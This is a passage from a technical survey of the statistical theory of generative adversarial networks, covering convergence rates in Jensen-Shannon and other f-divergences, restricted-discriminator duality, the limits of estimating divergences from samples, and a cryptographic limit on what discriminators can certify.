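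For $\beta=d=4$ the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the JS divergence takes about 2.8 times as much data. For $\beta=3$ and $d=300$ the rate is $n^{-1/51}$, and halving the divergence takes about $2\times10^{15}$ times as much data. The formula gives the same exponent for $\beta=1$ and $d=100$, but the theorems do not cover densities that rough.

The minimax rate for total variation, an integral probability metric, is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the square root of the JS rate. Halving a JS divergence is thus a smaller improvement than halving a total variation distance. With $\beta=4$ in ten dimensions, halving the JS divergence takes about five times as much data, and halving the total variation distance takes about 23 times as much.

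The sharper oracle inequality matters most in low dimension. Combining the same networks with the inequality of Biau and colleagues gives the rate $(\log n/n)^{2\beta/(4\beta+d)}$. For $\beta=d=4$, halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times under the sharper inequality. For $\beta=3$ and $d=300$, the factors are $2^{52}$ and $2^{51}$, and the difference hardly matters because neither amount of data is attainable.

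### How this fits with Lemma 1

The result seems to contradict Lemma 1 of Arora and colleagues, by which the JS divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is always $\log 2$. Although the JS divergence between samples is therefore uninformative, a GAN trained on samples can still converge in JS for two reasons, one involving the discriminator and the other the generator.

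A GAN's loss would measure the JS divergence between the real and generated samples only if the discriminator were unrestricted. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are both uniform on $[0,1]$ and we have 1,000 samples from each. An unrestricted discriminator can output 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one, so the JS estimated from the loss is $\log2\approx0.69$, although the true value is zero. If its outputs are confined to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, a discriminator that memorises the samples still gives an estimate of 0.59. But a logistic discriminator that uses only ten fixed features of $x$, fitted to the same samples, gives an estimate of about 0.0025 on average. By classical likelihood theory, this is the number of features divided by four times the number of samples from each distribution.

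A limited discriminator can therefore estimate the population JS far better than the exact JS between the samples does. This works only if the discriminator is rich enough to approximate $p/(p+q)$ closely for every $Q$ the generator can produce, that is, if $\Delta_D$ is small. The size of the discriminator therefore has to balance sampling error against approximation error.

The other part is that the empirical distribution in Lemma 1 has no density, so no generator that satisfies the assumptions of Belomestny and colleagues can produce it. In one dimension with $\Lambda=2$, every generated density lies between 1/2 and 2. An interval of length 0.01 around a training point then receives at most 2% of the generator's output, so the generator cannot concentrate on the training points.

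*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that the 2014 guarantee does not carry over to the sample-based objective used in training. If both networks can represent any function, the optimal generator for that objective need not have the density of the data. The paper suggests that the limited capacity of real networks may reduce this problem, and the later theorems confirm this for suitable classes of networks.

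Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues still applies to the discriminators of Belomestny and colleagues, which have a limited number of weights and so cannot distinguish $P$ from a large enough sample of it. A small training loss therefore implies a small JS divergence only if we already know that the generator has a smooth density. This restriction on the generator also weakens as the dimension grows. For $\Lambda=2$ in 100 dimensions, the generated density can be anywhere between $2^{-100}$ and $2^{100}$, which allows many distributions that are concentrated near a few points.

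### How demanding the assumptions are

The logarithm is unbounded near zero, so the proof needs a positive lower limit on the discriminator output $D$ and on $1-D$. For the theorem on rates, that limit must be at most $1/(\Lambda^{2d}+1)$ so that the discriminator class can represent the ideal discriminator. With $\Lambda=2$ and dimension $d=4$, the limit is at most 1/257. One of the constants that multiply the sampling error grows as the inverse square of the limit. It is about 290,000 when the limit is 1/257, and it exceeds $10^{120}$ in 100 dimensions with the same $\Lambda$.

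Belomestny and colleagues assume that a smooth invertible map generates the data. They regard this assumption as mild because results on optimal transport guarantee a smooth map whenever the density is smooth and bounded away from zero and infinity on a convex set. That is reasonable for many low-dimensional data sets. However, evidence suggests that photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If so, their density would be zero or nearly zero in most of the cube, and the theorem would not apply.

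The oracle inequality applies more broadly than the rate because it allows densities with respect to any fixed measure, including one on a lower-dimensional surface. In that case, all the generators must produce points on the same surface as the data, which no one can ensure when the surface is unknown.

The generator and discriminator are both sparse, with all weights between $-1$ and 1. For $\beta=d=4$, each has on the order of $n^{1/3}$ nonzero weights, far fewer than modern networks have. The generators must also be invertible with bounded stretching, like those of Bai and colleagues.

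The proof by Belomestny and colleagues also uses a stronger assumption than the one they state. They assume that the generators have smoothness 2, but the step that bounds $\Delta_D$ treats them as having smoothness $\beta+1$. Under the weaker assumption, the ideal discriminator could be much rougher than the proof supposes, and a network of the stated size might not approximate it well enough. Requiring the generators to have smoothness $\beta+1$ would probably repair the argument, but training would then have to satisfy one more constraint.

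**The constants.** The theorem holds for $n$ above some threshold $n_0$, but does not give its value. The approximation result used in the proof gives a rough idea of its size. With $\beta=d=4$ and a bound of 1 on the size of $g^*$ and its derivatives, the guaranteed error in the generator's derivatives falls below 1 only when $n$ is more than $10^{78}$. The true threshold may be far lower, because approximation theorems of this type have very crude constants. But the rate $n^{-2/3}$ is asymptotic, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a data set of realistic size.

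The theorem concerns the generator that exactly minimises the training loss against the best available discriminator. Biau and colleagues used alternating gradient steps in their experiments, and they acknowledge that this method may miss the minimum in more complex problems.

### Generators that contain the exact answer

Asatryan, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020), in *A Convenient Infinite Dimensional Framework for Generative Adversarial Learning*, removed the approximation errors by giving up neural networks. Their generators are all the invertible maps of the unit cube that have $k$ derivatives, with fixed bounds on the map, its inverse and their derivatives. They assume that the data density is positive everywhere on the cube and as smooth as the generators.

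This class contains a generator, built with the Rosenblatt transformation, that reproduces the data distribution exactly. For example, if each data point is a person's height and weight, the generator takes two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. It uses the first to pick the height below which that fraction of people fall. It uses the second to pick a weight in the same way, but only among people of that height. The resulting pairs have the same distribution as the data, and the procedure works one coordinate at a time in any dimension. If the density is smooth and positive, the map from random numbers to data is smooth and invertible.

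Asatryan and colleagues used smooth discriminators with outputs between fixed limits, which are wide enough for the class to contain $p/(p+q)$ for every generator. Both $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_D$ are therefore zero, and only the sampling error remains. They proved that the JS divergence then converges to zero with probability 1. If the density is also smooth enough, roughly of order above $1+d/2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. The limits on the generators can grow slowly with $n$, so they need not be known in advance.

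Like Biau and colleagues, they bound the sampling error by its worst case over all pairs, so their bound does not use the fact that this error is smaller near the solution. The table compares the bounds, ignoring logarithms.

| Bound | Data to halve JS, $\beta=d=4$ | Data to halve JS, $\beta=3$, $d=300$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of Biau and colleagues, with ReQU networks | 5.7 times | $4.5\times10^{15}$ times |
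| Asatryan and colleagues | 4 times | not covered |
| Belomestny and colleagues | 2.8 times | $2.3\times10^{15}$ times |

The constants are again enormous. One that multiplies $n^{-1/2}$ in the bound of Asatryan and colleagues is

$$\big[4(d!)^2d^{\,k+2}K^d\hat K^d\big]^{2^{k+4}},$$

where $K$ and $\hat K$ limit the size of the map and its inverse, and both are at least 1. In two dimensions with $k=2$, this is at least $256^{64}$, or about $10^{154}$. The result is best read as a proof that convergence in JS is possible at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

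Asatryan and colleagues also suggest a fix for densities that are zero in places, which is to add Gaussian noise to each data point and wrap any value that leaves the cube round to the opposite side. This makes the density smooth and positive, and the GAN then learns the noisy distribution. More noise makes the theorem's conditions easier to satisfy but moves the learned distribution further from the original.

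### The Brenier GAN and its four error terms

In *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks*, Drygala, Gottschalk and colleagues (2025) returned to neural networks and looked for a practical way to keep the generator invertible. They used Brenier's theorem that, under mild conditions, the map from one distribution to another that minimizes the average squared distance moved is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, this is the increasing function that turns uniform noise into the data, the same map that the Rosenblatt construction gives.

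In a Brenier GAN, a neural network represents a scalar-valued function $\phi$, and the generator is its gradient $\nabla\phi$. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, the gradient maps different noise inputs to different outputs, so the generated distribution has a density given by the change-of-variables formula. The density depends on the second derivatives of $\phi$, so the network uses the activation $\max(x,0)^3$, whose second derivative is continuous.

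A standard network need not be convex. Drygala and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that checks convexity at randomly drawn points. They prove that a large enough penalty makes every solution strictly convex. In their experiments on small images and low-dimensional distributions such as Gaussian mixtures, the penalty mostly dropped to zero after a few epochs and rarely became positive again. This suggests that the constraint is easy to satisfy on problems of that size.

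Their analysis splits the error of the trained generator into four parts:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\le\Delta_T+\Delta_D+2\Delta_S+\Delta_G.$$

$\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_D$ are the generator and discriminator errors, as before. $\Delta_S$ is the largest difference between the sample loss and the population loss over all pairs of networks. $\Delta_T$ is the training error, which is the trained generator's excess loss over the best available generator on the same samples. It corresponds to $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ in the Wasserstein bounds.

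The proof tracks how the loss changes through a series of replacements. It starts with the trained generator and its ideal discriminator, whose loss on the populations is $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)-\log2$. Replacing the ideal discriminator with the best available one changes the loss by at most $\Delta_D$. Moving from the populations to the samples changes it by at most $\Delta_S$, replacing the trained generator with the best one on the samples by at most $\Delta_T$, and returning to the populations by at most another $\Delta_S$. Allowing the ideal discriminator again can only raise the loss, and the lowest loss that any generator can then reach is $\Delta_G-\log2$.

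Drygala and colleagues prove that the first three network and sampling errors can be made as small as desired with large enough networks and samples, so the JS divergence can come arbitrarily close to the training error, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. They do not give a rate. They assume less smoothness than Belomestny and colleagues do, since the density needs only slightly more than one derivative, but the density must still be positive on the whole cube.

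Bounding $\Delta_D$ was the hardest part, because the gradient of $\phi$ can map some noise inputs outside the cube or leave part of the cube uncovered. The ideal discriminator then jumps at the edge of the region the generator covers, and a continuous network cannot reproduce a jump exactly. Drygala and colleagues showed that the network approximates it poorly only in a thin layer around that edge, and that the layer's volume shrinks as the network grows.

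The other theorems on JS assume that $\Delta_T$ is zero. $\Delta_T$ is also hard to measure in practice, because computing it requires the best discriminator for the trained generator and the lowest loss any generator can reach, and ordinary GAN training provides neither. Arjovsky and Bottou's test with a fresh discriminator gives a partial check. If the fresh discriminator separates real from generated samples much better than the old one, the loss reported during training was too low, and $\Delta_T$ may be large.

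## Other f-divergences: efficiency, duality and estimation limits, 2010 to 2026

In the oracle inequality for JS, a GAN's error grows with the gap between its discriminators and the ideal one. Every f-GAN has this problem because it relies on a variational formula in which any function gives a lower bound on the divergence and only $f'(p/q)$ gives the exact value. Nguyen and colleagues had already studied how well such a formula estimates a divergence from samples, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2010.

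### Estimating a divergence from samples

For KL they used the formula in the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sup_{g>0}\ \mathbb E_P[\log g]-\mathbb E_Q[g]+1,$$

which reaches its maximum at $g=p/q$. Replacing the two averages by sample averages and maximising over a class of functions gives an estimate of the density ratio and an estimate of the KL divergence. Suppose that the class contains the true ratio, that its functions all lie between two positive constants, and that they have smoothness $\alpha>d/2$ in $d$ dimensions. With $n$ samples from each distribution, the error in the ratio then shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ and the error in KL as $n^{-1/2}$. Neither rate can be improved.

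The KL estimate converges faster than the ratio estimate because, as with the GAN loss, a small error near the optimum changes the value only quadratically. Here the change is about $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which is less than $n^{-1/2}$ when $\alpha>d/2$, leaving mainly the ordinary noise in two sample averages. In ten dimensions with $\alpha=6$, halving the error takes about 13 times as much data for the ratio and four times as much for KL. For images with 3,072 dimensions, the ratio would need smoothness above 1,536 for KL to converge at this rate.

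Nguyen and colleagues used kernel functions, for which the maximisation becomes a convex problem with one variable per sample, so a standard solver finds the optimum. A neural-network discriminator has no such guarantee. It also rarely satisfies the assumption that the class contains the true ratio, as Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, pointed out. They bounded the approximation error and the sampling error together for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons. For KL on the unit cube the expected error is at most of order

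$$d^{1/2}k^{-1/2}+d^{3/2}(\log k)^7\,n^{-1/2}.$$

The hidden constant depends on $M$, a bound on both the KL divergence and the roughness of the log-density ratio. Roughness is measured by writing the function as a sum of waves and adding up their amplitudes, each multiplied by its squared frequency. In $d$ dimensions, this total is finite if the log-density ratio has $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+3$ bounded derivatives, or 8 for $d=10$ and 1,539 for $d=3{,}072$. Gaussians cut off at the edges of the cube meet this condition.

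If $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, the error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms, and Sreekumar and Goldfeld proved that no estimator of KL can do better. Their sampling term hardly depends on the number of neurons because they limit the total size of the output weights, whereas the bound in Arora and colleagues' theorem depends on the number of weights. *Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences*, an earlier conference paper by Sreekumar, Zhang and Goldfeld (2021), had a sampling term that grew faster with $k$. It also showed that the approximation error for the hardest functions in a similar class cannot shrink much faster than $k^{-1/2-1/d}$, so there is little room for improvement in high dimension.

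The logarithmic factor can be large. Since $M$ is usually unknown, Sreekumar and Goldfeld let the weight limits grow as $\log\log k$. The KL objective contains the exponential of the network's output, and this exponential can then be as large as $(\log k)^6$. For 10,000 neurons, $(\log k)^7$ is about 5.6 million. The approximation guarantee holds only when $\log\log k$ exceeds $M$, which takes about 1,600 neurons for $M=2$ and 500 million for $M=3$. Fixing the limits in advance would avoid this requirement, but the constant would then grow exponentially with $M$.

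The same analysis also covers the chi-squared divergence, with $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, and the squared Hellinger distance, with $f(u)=(\sqrt u-1)^2$. Total variation is harder because its ideal discriminator outputs 1 where $p\ge q$ and $-1$ elsewhere, and a function with such jumps has infinite roughness. Sreekumar and Goldfeld smoothed the jumps first, but the resulting rate gets worse with dimension. If the log-density ratio is merely continuous, they prove that the KL estimate converges, but only for networks with at most $\tfrac14\log n$ neurons, which allows three neurons for a million samples.

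Both Sreekumar papers note how these bounds differ from the theorems of Arora and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Those theorems compare the neural-net distance on samples with the neural-net distance on populations, whereas these bounds compare the sample value with the divergence itself. If one freezes a generator and trains a new discriminator on fresh samples, a small value implies a small KL divergence, provided that the log-density ratio is smooth. The theorem assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are fixed before the samples are drawn, so it does not cover the loss during training, when each generator depends on the same data.

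### How much the choice of f matters

Shen and colleagues asked whether the choice of $f$ affects the trained generator. They assumed that the generator has a fixed number of weights, that the discriminator class includes the log-density ratio for every generator, and that training uses $\lambda$ generated samples for each real one.

If some setting of the weights reproduces $P$ exactly, then as $n$ grows, the errors in the learned weights have the same distribution for every $f$ that Shen and colleagues consider (KL, reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger). This is partly because every smooth f-divergence is approximately $f''(1)/2$ times the chi-squared divergence near $p=q$. KL, for example, is about four times JS there, and a constant factor does not move the minimum. This approximation applies to exact divergences, so Shen and colleagues also had to show that the noise in the trained discriminator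 has the same effect for each $f$.

The variance compares well with the classical optimum. To learn the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance, it is enough to use linear discriminators, and the variance of each coordinate is about

$$\frac1n\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big),$$

whereas maximum likelihood, which no asymptotically unbiased method can beat, has variance $1/n$. With one generated sample per real sample, the GAN wastes half of the data. With 100, it wastes about 1%.

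For other distributions they proposed a "local GAN", which starts from weights that an ordinary GAN has already brought within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the true ones. It then trains against linear combinations of the score, the gradient of $\log q$ with respect to the generator's weights. Close to the solution, the log-density ratio is nearly linear in the score, so these discriminators are enough, and the variance is again $1+1/\lambda$ times that of maximum likelihood. A larger discriminator class can increase the variance. The method requires computing or estimating the score, which is impossible for most GAN generators. Where the generator's density is available, one could use maximum likelihood directly. The result is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, since it shows that adversarial training need not lose statistical accuracy.

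When no generator can reproduce $P$, different choices of $f$ lead to different generators, however much data there is. In one example, the data come from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 2.12, and the generator is a Gaussian with mean zero and adjustable standard deviation $\theta$. Minimising KL gives $\theta=2.12$, and minimising reverse KL gives 1.88. In another example, the data come from $N(1,1)$ and the generator's mean is still fixed at zero. KL then gives $\theta=1.41$, because a wider Gaussian covers the data better, while reverse KL gives 1 and JS falls in between.

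Shen and colleagues also found a way to improve f-GANs in this case. For any $f$, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the generator's weights is

$$-\,\mathbb E_z\!\left[s(x)\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_x\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],\qquad x=G_\theta(z).$$

Each generated point moves in the direction in which real data become more common relative to generated data. The choice of $f$ affects only the strength $s$ of this push, which is $p/q$ for KL, $p/(p+q)$ for twice JS and 1 for reverse KL. KL therefore pushes hardest at points the generator produces too rarely. No $f$ gives any push where the generator produces nothing, because the gradient is an average over generated points.

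Every $f$ needs the same log-density ratio, so one can estimate that ratio in the most accurate way and insert $s$ afterwards. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Estimation (AGE), trains the discriminator by logistic regression, the standard maximum-likelihood method for a two-class problem, whichever $f$ the generator uses. They proved that when the model cannot match the data and $\lambda$ is finite and above 1, AGE's discriminator has lower variance than that of the corresponding f-GAN. As $\lambda$ grows, this difference vanishes for the KL version of f-GAN but not for the other three. The generator's variance is also lower if the generator and discriminator train on separate generated samples. With shared samples, the comparison for KL remains open.

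The discriminators were tested on two Gaussians in the plane, with 10,000 "real" samples and 100,000 "generated" ones. The table gives the total variance of the discriminator's six weights over 500 repetitions for increasing shifts between the two means.

| Shift in each coordinate | Logistic regression (AGE) | f-GAN, KL | f-GAN, reverse KL | f-GAN, JS | f-GAN, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
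| 0 | 0.040 | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 26.6 | 9.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

KL does poorly because its loss averages the estimated ratio $p/q$ over generated samples, and a few samples with huge ratios can dominate that average. In this experiment, the generated Gaussian has half the variance of the real one, the point where the variance of the true ratio becomes infinite. The theorem assumes that all the variances are finite, so it does not strictly cover the KL column. The logistic loss grows only logarithmically with the ratio, so it avoids this problem.

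For the generator, the gap between f-GAN and AGE depends on the number of generated samples. On the Laplace example with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, the variance of $\theta$ was 23.6 for the KL version of f-GAN and 0.0135 for AGE. With 1,000 generated samples per real one, the variances were 0.0056 and 0.0055, close to the 0.0056 given by the classical formula for maximum likelihood. For reverse KL, a gap remained even with that many generated samples (0.0054 against 0.0041). These problems have a single unknown weight and discriminators that contain the exact ratio, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how much AGE would help a large image model.

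### Duality for restricted discriminators

All of Shen and colleagues' results assume that the discriminators contain the log-density ratio. Without that assumption, the objective is the restricted f-divergence $D_{f,H}$, and a duality theorem describes what it measures. Liu and Chaudhuri proved a version in 2018, and others have extended it. If the discriminator class $H$ is convex, and adding a constant to any discriminator gives another one in the class, then

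$$D_{f,H}(P\|Q)=\inf_{R}\ \big\{d_H(P,R)+D_f(R\|Q)\big\},$$

where $R$ ranges over all probability distributions and $d_H$ is the IPM over the discriminators, here without the absolute value. One travels from the data to the model in two steps, with an intermediate distribution $R$ as the stop. The IPM is the cost of the first step, the full f-divergence is the cost of the second, and the objective equals the cheapest total.

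Half of this has a one-line proof. For any discriminator $h$ and any $R$, the variational bound gives $\mathbb E_R[h]-\mathbb E_Q[f^*(h)]\le D_f(R\|Q)$. Adding $\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_R[h]$ to both sides and taking the supremum over $h\in H$ shows that the objective is at most $D_f(R\|Q)+\sup_{h\in H}(\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_R[h])$ for every $R$. This half needs no conditions on $H$, so it holds for neural networks, which do not form a convex class. The other half, that some sequence of $R$ makes the two sides equal in the limit, uses a minimax theorem and needs the conditions.

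In one example, the divergence is KL, $P=N(\delta,1)$, $Q=N(0,1)$, and the discriminators are linear functions with slopes between $-1$ and 1 plus any constant. The best intermediate distribution is a Gaussian $N(m,1)$. Its IPM from $P$ is $\delta-m$ and its KL divergence from $Q$ is $m^2/2$, and the objective is the smallest possible sum of the two. If $\delta\le1$, the minimum is at $m=\delta$, and the objective equals the KL divergence $\delta^2/2$ between $P$ and $Q$. If $\delta>1$, the minimum is at $m=1$, and the objective is $\delta-\tfrac12$. At $\delta=3$, the objective is 2.5, the IPM between $P$ and $Q$ is 3, and the KL divergence is 4.5.

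Choosing $R=P$ or $R=Q$ shows that the objective is never larger than the f-divergence or the IPM. A small training loss therefore does not prove that either is small, and both can be very large at once. Suppose that the data form two equally common clusters on a line, each spread evenly over an interval of length 0.04, with centres 1,000 apart. The generator outputs only the two centres, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Let $R$ put probability 1/2 on each centre. The IPM between $P$ and $R$ is at most 0.01 for any 1-Lipschitz discriminators, and the KL divergence from $R$ to $Q$ is about 0.005. The objective is therefore at most about 0.015, yet $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite because the generator misses almost every data point, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is about 50 because 5% of the probability is in the wrong cluster. The objective stays small because the IPM is insensitive to the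 missing spread within clusters, the KL divergence is insensitive to the wrong cluster probabilities, and the choice of $R$ lets each error be measured by the divergence that is less sensitive to it.

If $H$ contains $f'(p/q)$, the objective equals the f-divergence, so a small objective does prove closeness in that divergence. Zhang and colleagues gave a weaker condition under which the objective is zero only when $P=Q$. It requires that weighted sums of the discriminators without their output activation, such as the logistic function at the end of a GAN discriminator, can approximate every bounded continuous function. Their condition for the neural-net distance, which requires this of the discriminators with the activation included, is necessary but not sufficient here.

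In the original GAN loss, let $D=\sigma(\epsilon h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $h$ is the network's output before it and $\epsilon$ is small. Replacing a constant discriminator of 1/2 with this $D$ raises the objective by about $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_Q[h])$. If no discriminator can improve on 1/2, every such $h$ must have the same mean under $P$ and $Q$. If sums of these functions can also approximate any continuous function, $P$ and $Q$ must be the same. As with the neural-net distance, this doesn't establish how small a nonzero value must be to guarantee that $P$ and $Q$ are close.

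The duality also helps to explain a result of Liu and Chaudhuri about KL with linear discriminators, which are weighted sums of fixed features. They found that the best generator combines the maximum-likelihood solution with the method-of-moments solution, which matches the feature averages. If the weights have no limit, the first step adds nothing to the objective when $R$ has the same feature averages as the data, and makes it infinite otherwise. The generator therefore minimises its KL divergence from the nearest distribution with the right averages. This can give a very poor fit. In Shen and colleagues' example, the data follow $N(1,1)$ and the generator is $N(0,\theta^2)$, for which maximum likelihood gives $\theta=1.41$. If the only feature is $x$, the GAN objective is $1/(2\theta^2)$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so the GAN makes $\theta$ as large as it can.

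### Using the discriminator to correct a trained model

Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, found the intermediate distribution explicitly. Let $h^*$ be the best discriminator between the data and a trained model $Q$. Under conditions on $f$, an optimal $R$ is the distribution $Q^H$ with density

$$q^H(x)=(f')^{-1}\big(h^*(x)\big)\,q(x).$$

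With the GAN loss, the refined model multiplies the original model's density at $x$ by $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Where the discriminator outputs 0.8, the refined model's density is four times the original's. With an ideal discriminator the factor is $p/q$, and the refined model is exactly $P$.

Substituting this $R$ into the duality and rearranging gives

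$$d_H(P,Q^H)=D_{f,H}(P\|Q)-D_f(Q^H\|Q).$$

Since $D_{f,H}$ is at most $d_H(P,Q)$, refinement reduces the IPM between the model and the data by at least $D_f(Q^H\|Q)$. In the Gaussian example with $\delta=3$, the refined model is $N(1,1)$, and the IPM falls from 3 to $2.5-0.5=2$.

In practice only the training sample $\hat P$ is available. Husain and colleagues bound the distance from the refined model to the population distribution, with probability at least $1-\eta_0$, by

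$$D_{f,H}(\hat P\|Q)-D_f(Q^H\|Q)+2R_n(H)+2\|H\|\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta_0)}{2n}},$$

where $R_n(H)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the discriminators and $\|H\|$ is their largest absolute output. The printed theorem has $R_n(H)$ without the factor 2, which the standard argument requires. The duality also needs a class to which one can add any constant, and that would make both $R_n(H)$ and $\|H\|$ infinite. Constants do not affect an IPM, so one can leave them out when measuring the class.

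More powerful discriminators correct more errors but have a larger complexity term, so Husain and colleagues recommend regularised discriminators over the most expressive ones. Zhang and colleagues described the same trade-off for GANs, and the guarantee has the same weakness, because it uses the discriminators' own IPM. Refinement also only reweights what the model already produces, so if $Q$ never generates some kind of image, neither does $Q^H$.

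The method works for any generative model, but Husain and colleagues apply it mainly to diffusion models, where it adds the gradient of $\log (f')^{-1}(h^*)$ to the learned score at each noise level. With the GAN loss, this is the discriminator guidance that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022 with good experimental results. Husain and colleagues warn that following the corrected scores alone does not produce samples from $Q^H$, and that other techniques exist to fix this. They leave experiments with other choices of $f$ to future work.

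### What samples cannot show

The estimation bounds above assume smooth density ratios. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an f-divergence between raw samples gives almost no information about the populations, as in Arora and colleagues' Gaussian example. Wang and Lim (2025), in *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence*, make the same point with total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set. The total variation between a Gaussian and a finite sample from it is always 1, because the set can consist of exactly the sampled points.

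The difficulty goes away if we allow only simple sets. On the real line, we can use rays, which contain every number up to some threshold. The largest difference is then the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which averages about 0.027 for 1,000 samples and, by the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, goes to zero as $n$ grows. Wang and Lim defined a version of every f-divergence over rays and proved that it also goes to zero. Restricting the sets plays the same role as restricting the discriminators in a GAN, though Wang and Lim's convergence theorem is for one-dimensional data.

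KL is also infinite whenever the model misses anything in the data, however rare. Suppose a researcher has 60,000 samples from each distribution and wants an upper limit on KL that is valid without any assumptions. If the model never produced a kind of image that makes up one in six million of the data, KL would be infinite, but the 60,000 data samples would have a 99% chance of containing no such image. Any valid upper limit must therefore nearly always be infinite.

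JS is not sensitive to rare events, but samples still give no useful upper limit on it without further assumptions. If a continuous model is replaced by a list of $3.6\times10^{11}$ of its own outputs, its JS divergence from continuous data becomes $\log2$, the maximum. Yet 60,000 draws from the list have at most a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, and without a repeat they look just like draws from the original model. With so many distinct outputs, the maximal divergence reflects a weakness of JS more than a defect in the generator.

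Samples can give a lower bound on KL divergence, but only a weak one. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any assumption-free, high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from $n$ samples is at most of order $\log n$. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the result for KL itself. If a method's output is below $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every pair of distributions, then it is also below $\log n$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$.

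A short argument gives this bound. Let $Q'$ be the mixture that draws from $P$ with probability $1/n$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Its density is at least $p/n$ everywhere, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q')\le\log n$, and the method's output on samples from $Q'$ can exceed $\log n$ with probability at most $\delta$. But $n$ draws from $Q'$ all come from $Q$ with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is at least 1/4 for $n\ge2$. In that case they have the same distribution as $n$ draws from $Q$, so the method's output on samples from $Q$ can exceed $\log n$ with probability at most $4\delta$.

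With 60,000 samples, $\log n$ is 11, so no assumption-free method can show that a KL divergence is larger than 11. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 10 apart have a KL divergence of 50, and proving without assumptions that it is this large would take about $5\times10^{21}$ samples. If one knows that both distributions are Gaussian with variance 1, one can estimate the divergence to within about 1 from 200 samples of each.

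## A cryptographic limit on what discriminators can certify, 2022

Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues describes a learned distribution that a discriminator of limited size cannot tell from the data. Its generator stores its outputs one by one, though, so it needs more weights than the discriminator has. One might hope to avoid the problem by making the discriminator much larger than the generator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, gave strong evidence that this is not enough. ("Minimax" in the title refers to the game between generator and discriminator, not to minimax rates, and this Chen is not the Chen of the 2020 convergence bound.)

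"Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs" examines whether a generator of polynomial size must be close to the data in Wasserstein distance if no discriminator of polynomial size can detect a difference. Polynomial means at most some fixed power of the number of noise inputs. The question concerns the population loss, so there is no sampling error. If the discriminators could be exponentially large, the answer would be yes, because such networks can approximate every Lipschitz function. For polynomial size, the answer is no if a widely believed conjecture in cryptography is true.

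### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. A test outputs yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between its chances of outputting yes on the two kinds of string. The largest advantage over all possible tests is the total variation distance. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) points out that two distributions can be indistinguishable to efficient tests even if they never produce the same string.

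For example, a seed of 50 bits has about $10^{15}$ possible values, so a function that stretches it to 200 bits can produce at most about $10^{15}$ of the roughly $10^{60}$ possible strings. A test that looks each string up in a list of all the outputs has an advantage of almost 1, but the list doubles with every extra bit of seed. The definition requires only that the advantage of every polynomial-size circuit shrinks faster than any inverse power of the seed length.

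Chen and colleagues need a pseudorandom generator that is $k$-local, meaning that each output bit depends on at most $k$ bits of the seed. They assume that, for some constants $k$ and $c>1$, such generators exist and stretch $m$ bits to at least $m^c$.

Locality keeps the GAN generator simple. A ReLU network can simulate any Boolean circuit, but its Lipschitz constant may grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. It would be no surprise if a generator far steeper than the discriminators fooled them.

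Nobody has proved the conjecture. Proving that any pseudorandom generator of this strength exists would also prove P ≠ NP, because anyone who has the seed can quickly check that a string is an output. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) restates the standard result that cryptographic pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist.

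Local pseudorandom generators require a stronger assumption. According to *Limits on Low-Degree Pseudorandom Generators*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz derived them from one-way functions that shallow circuits can compute, but these generators add only $n^\varepsilon$ bits to an $n$-bit seed, for some small $\varepsilon$. In *Pseudorandom Generators with Long Stretch and Low locality*, Applebaum (2011) wrote that it was unclear whether local generators could even stretch $n$ bits to $2n$.

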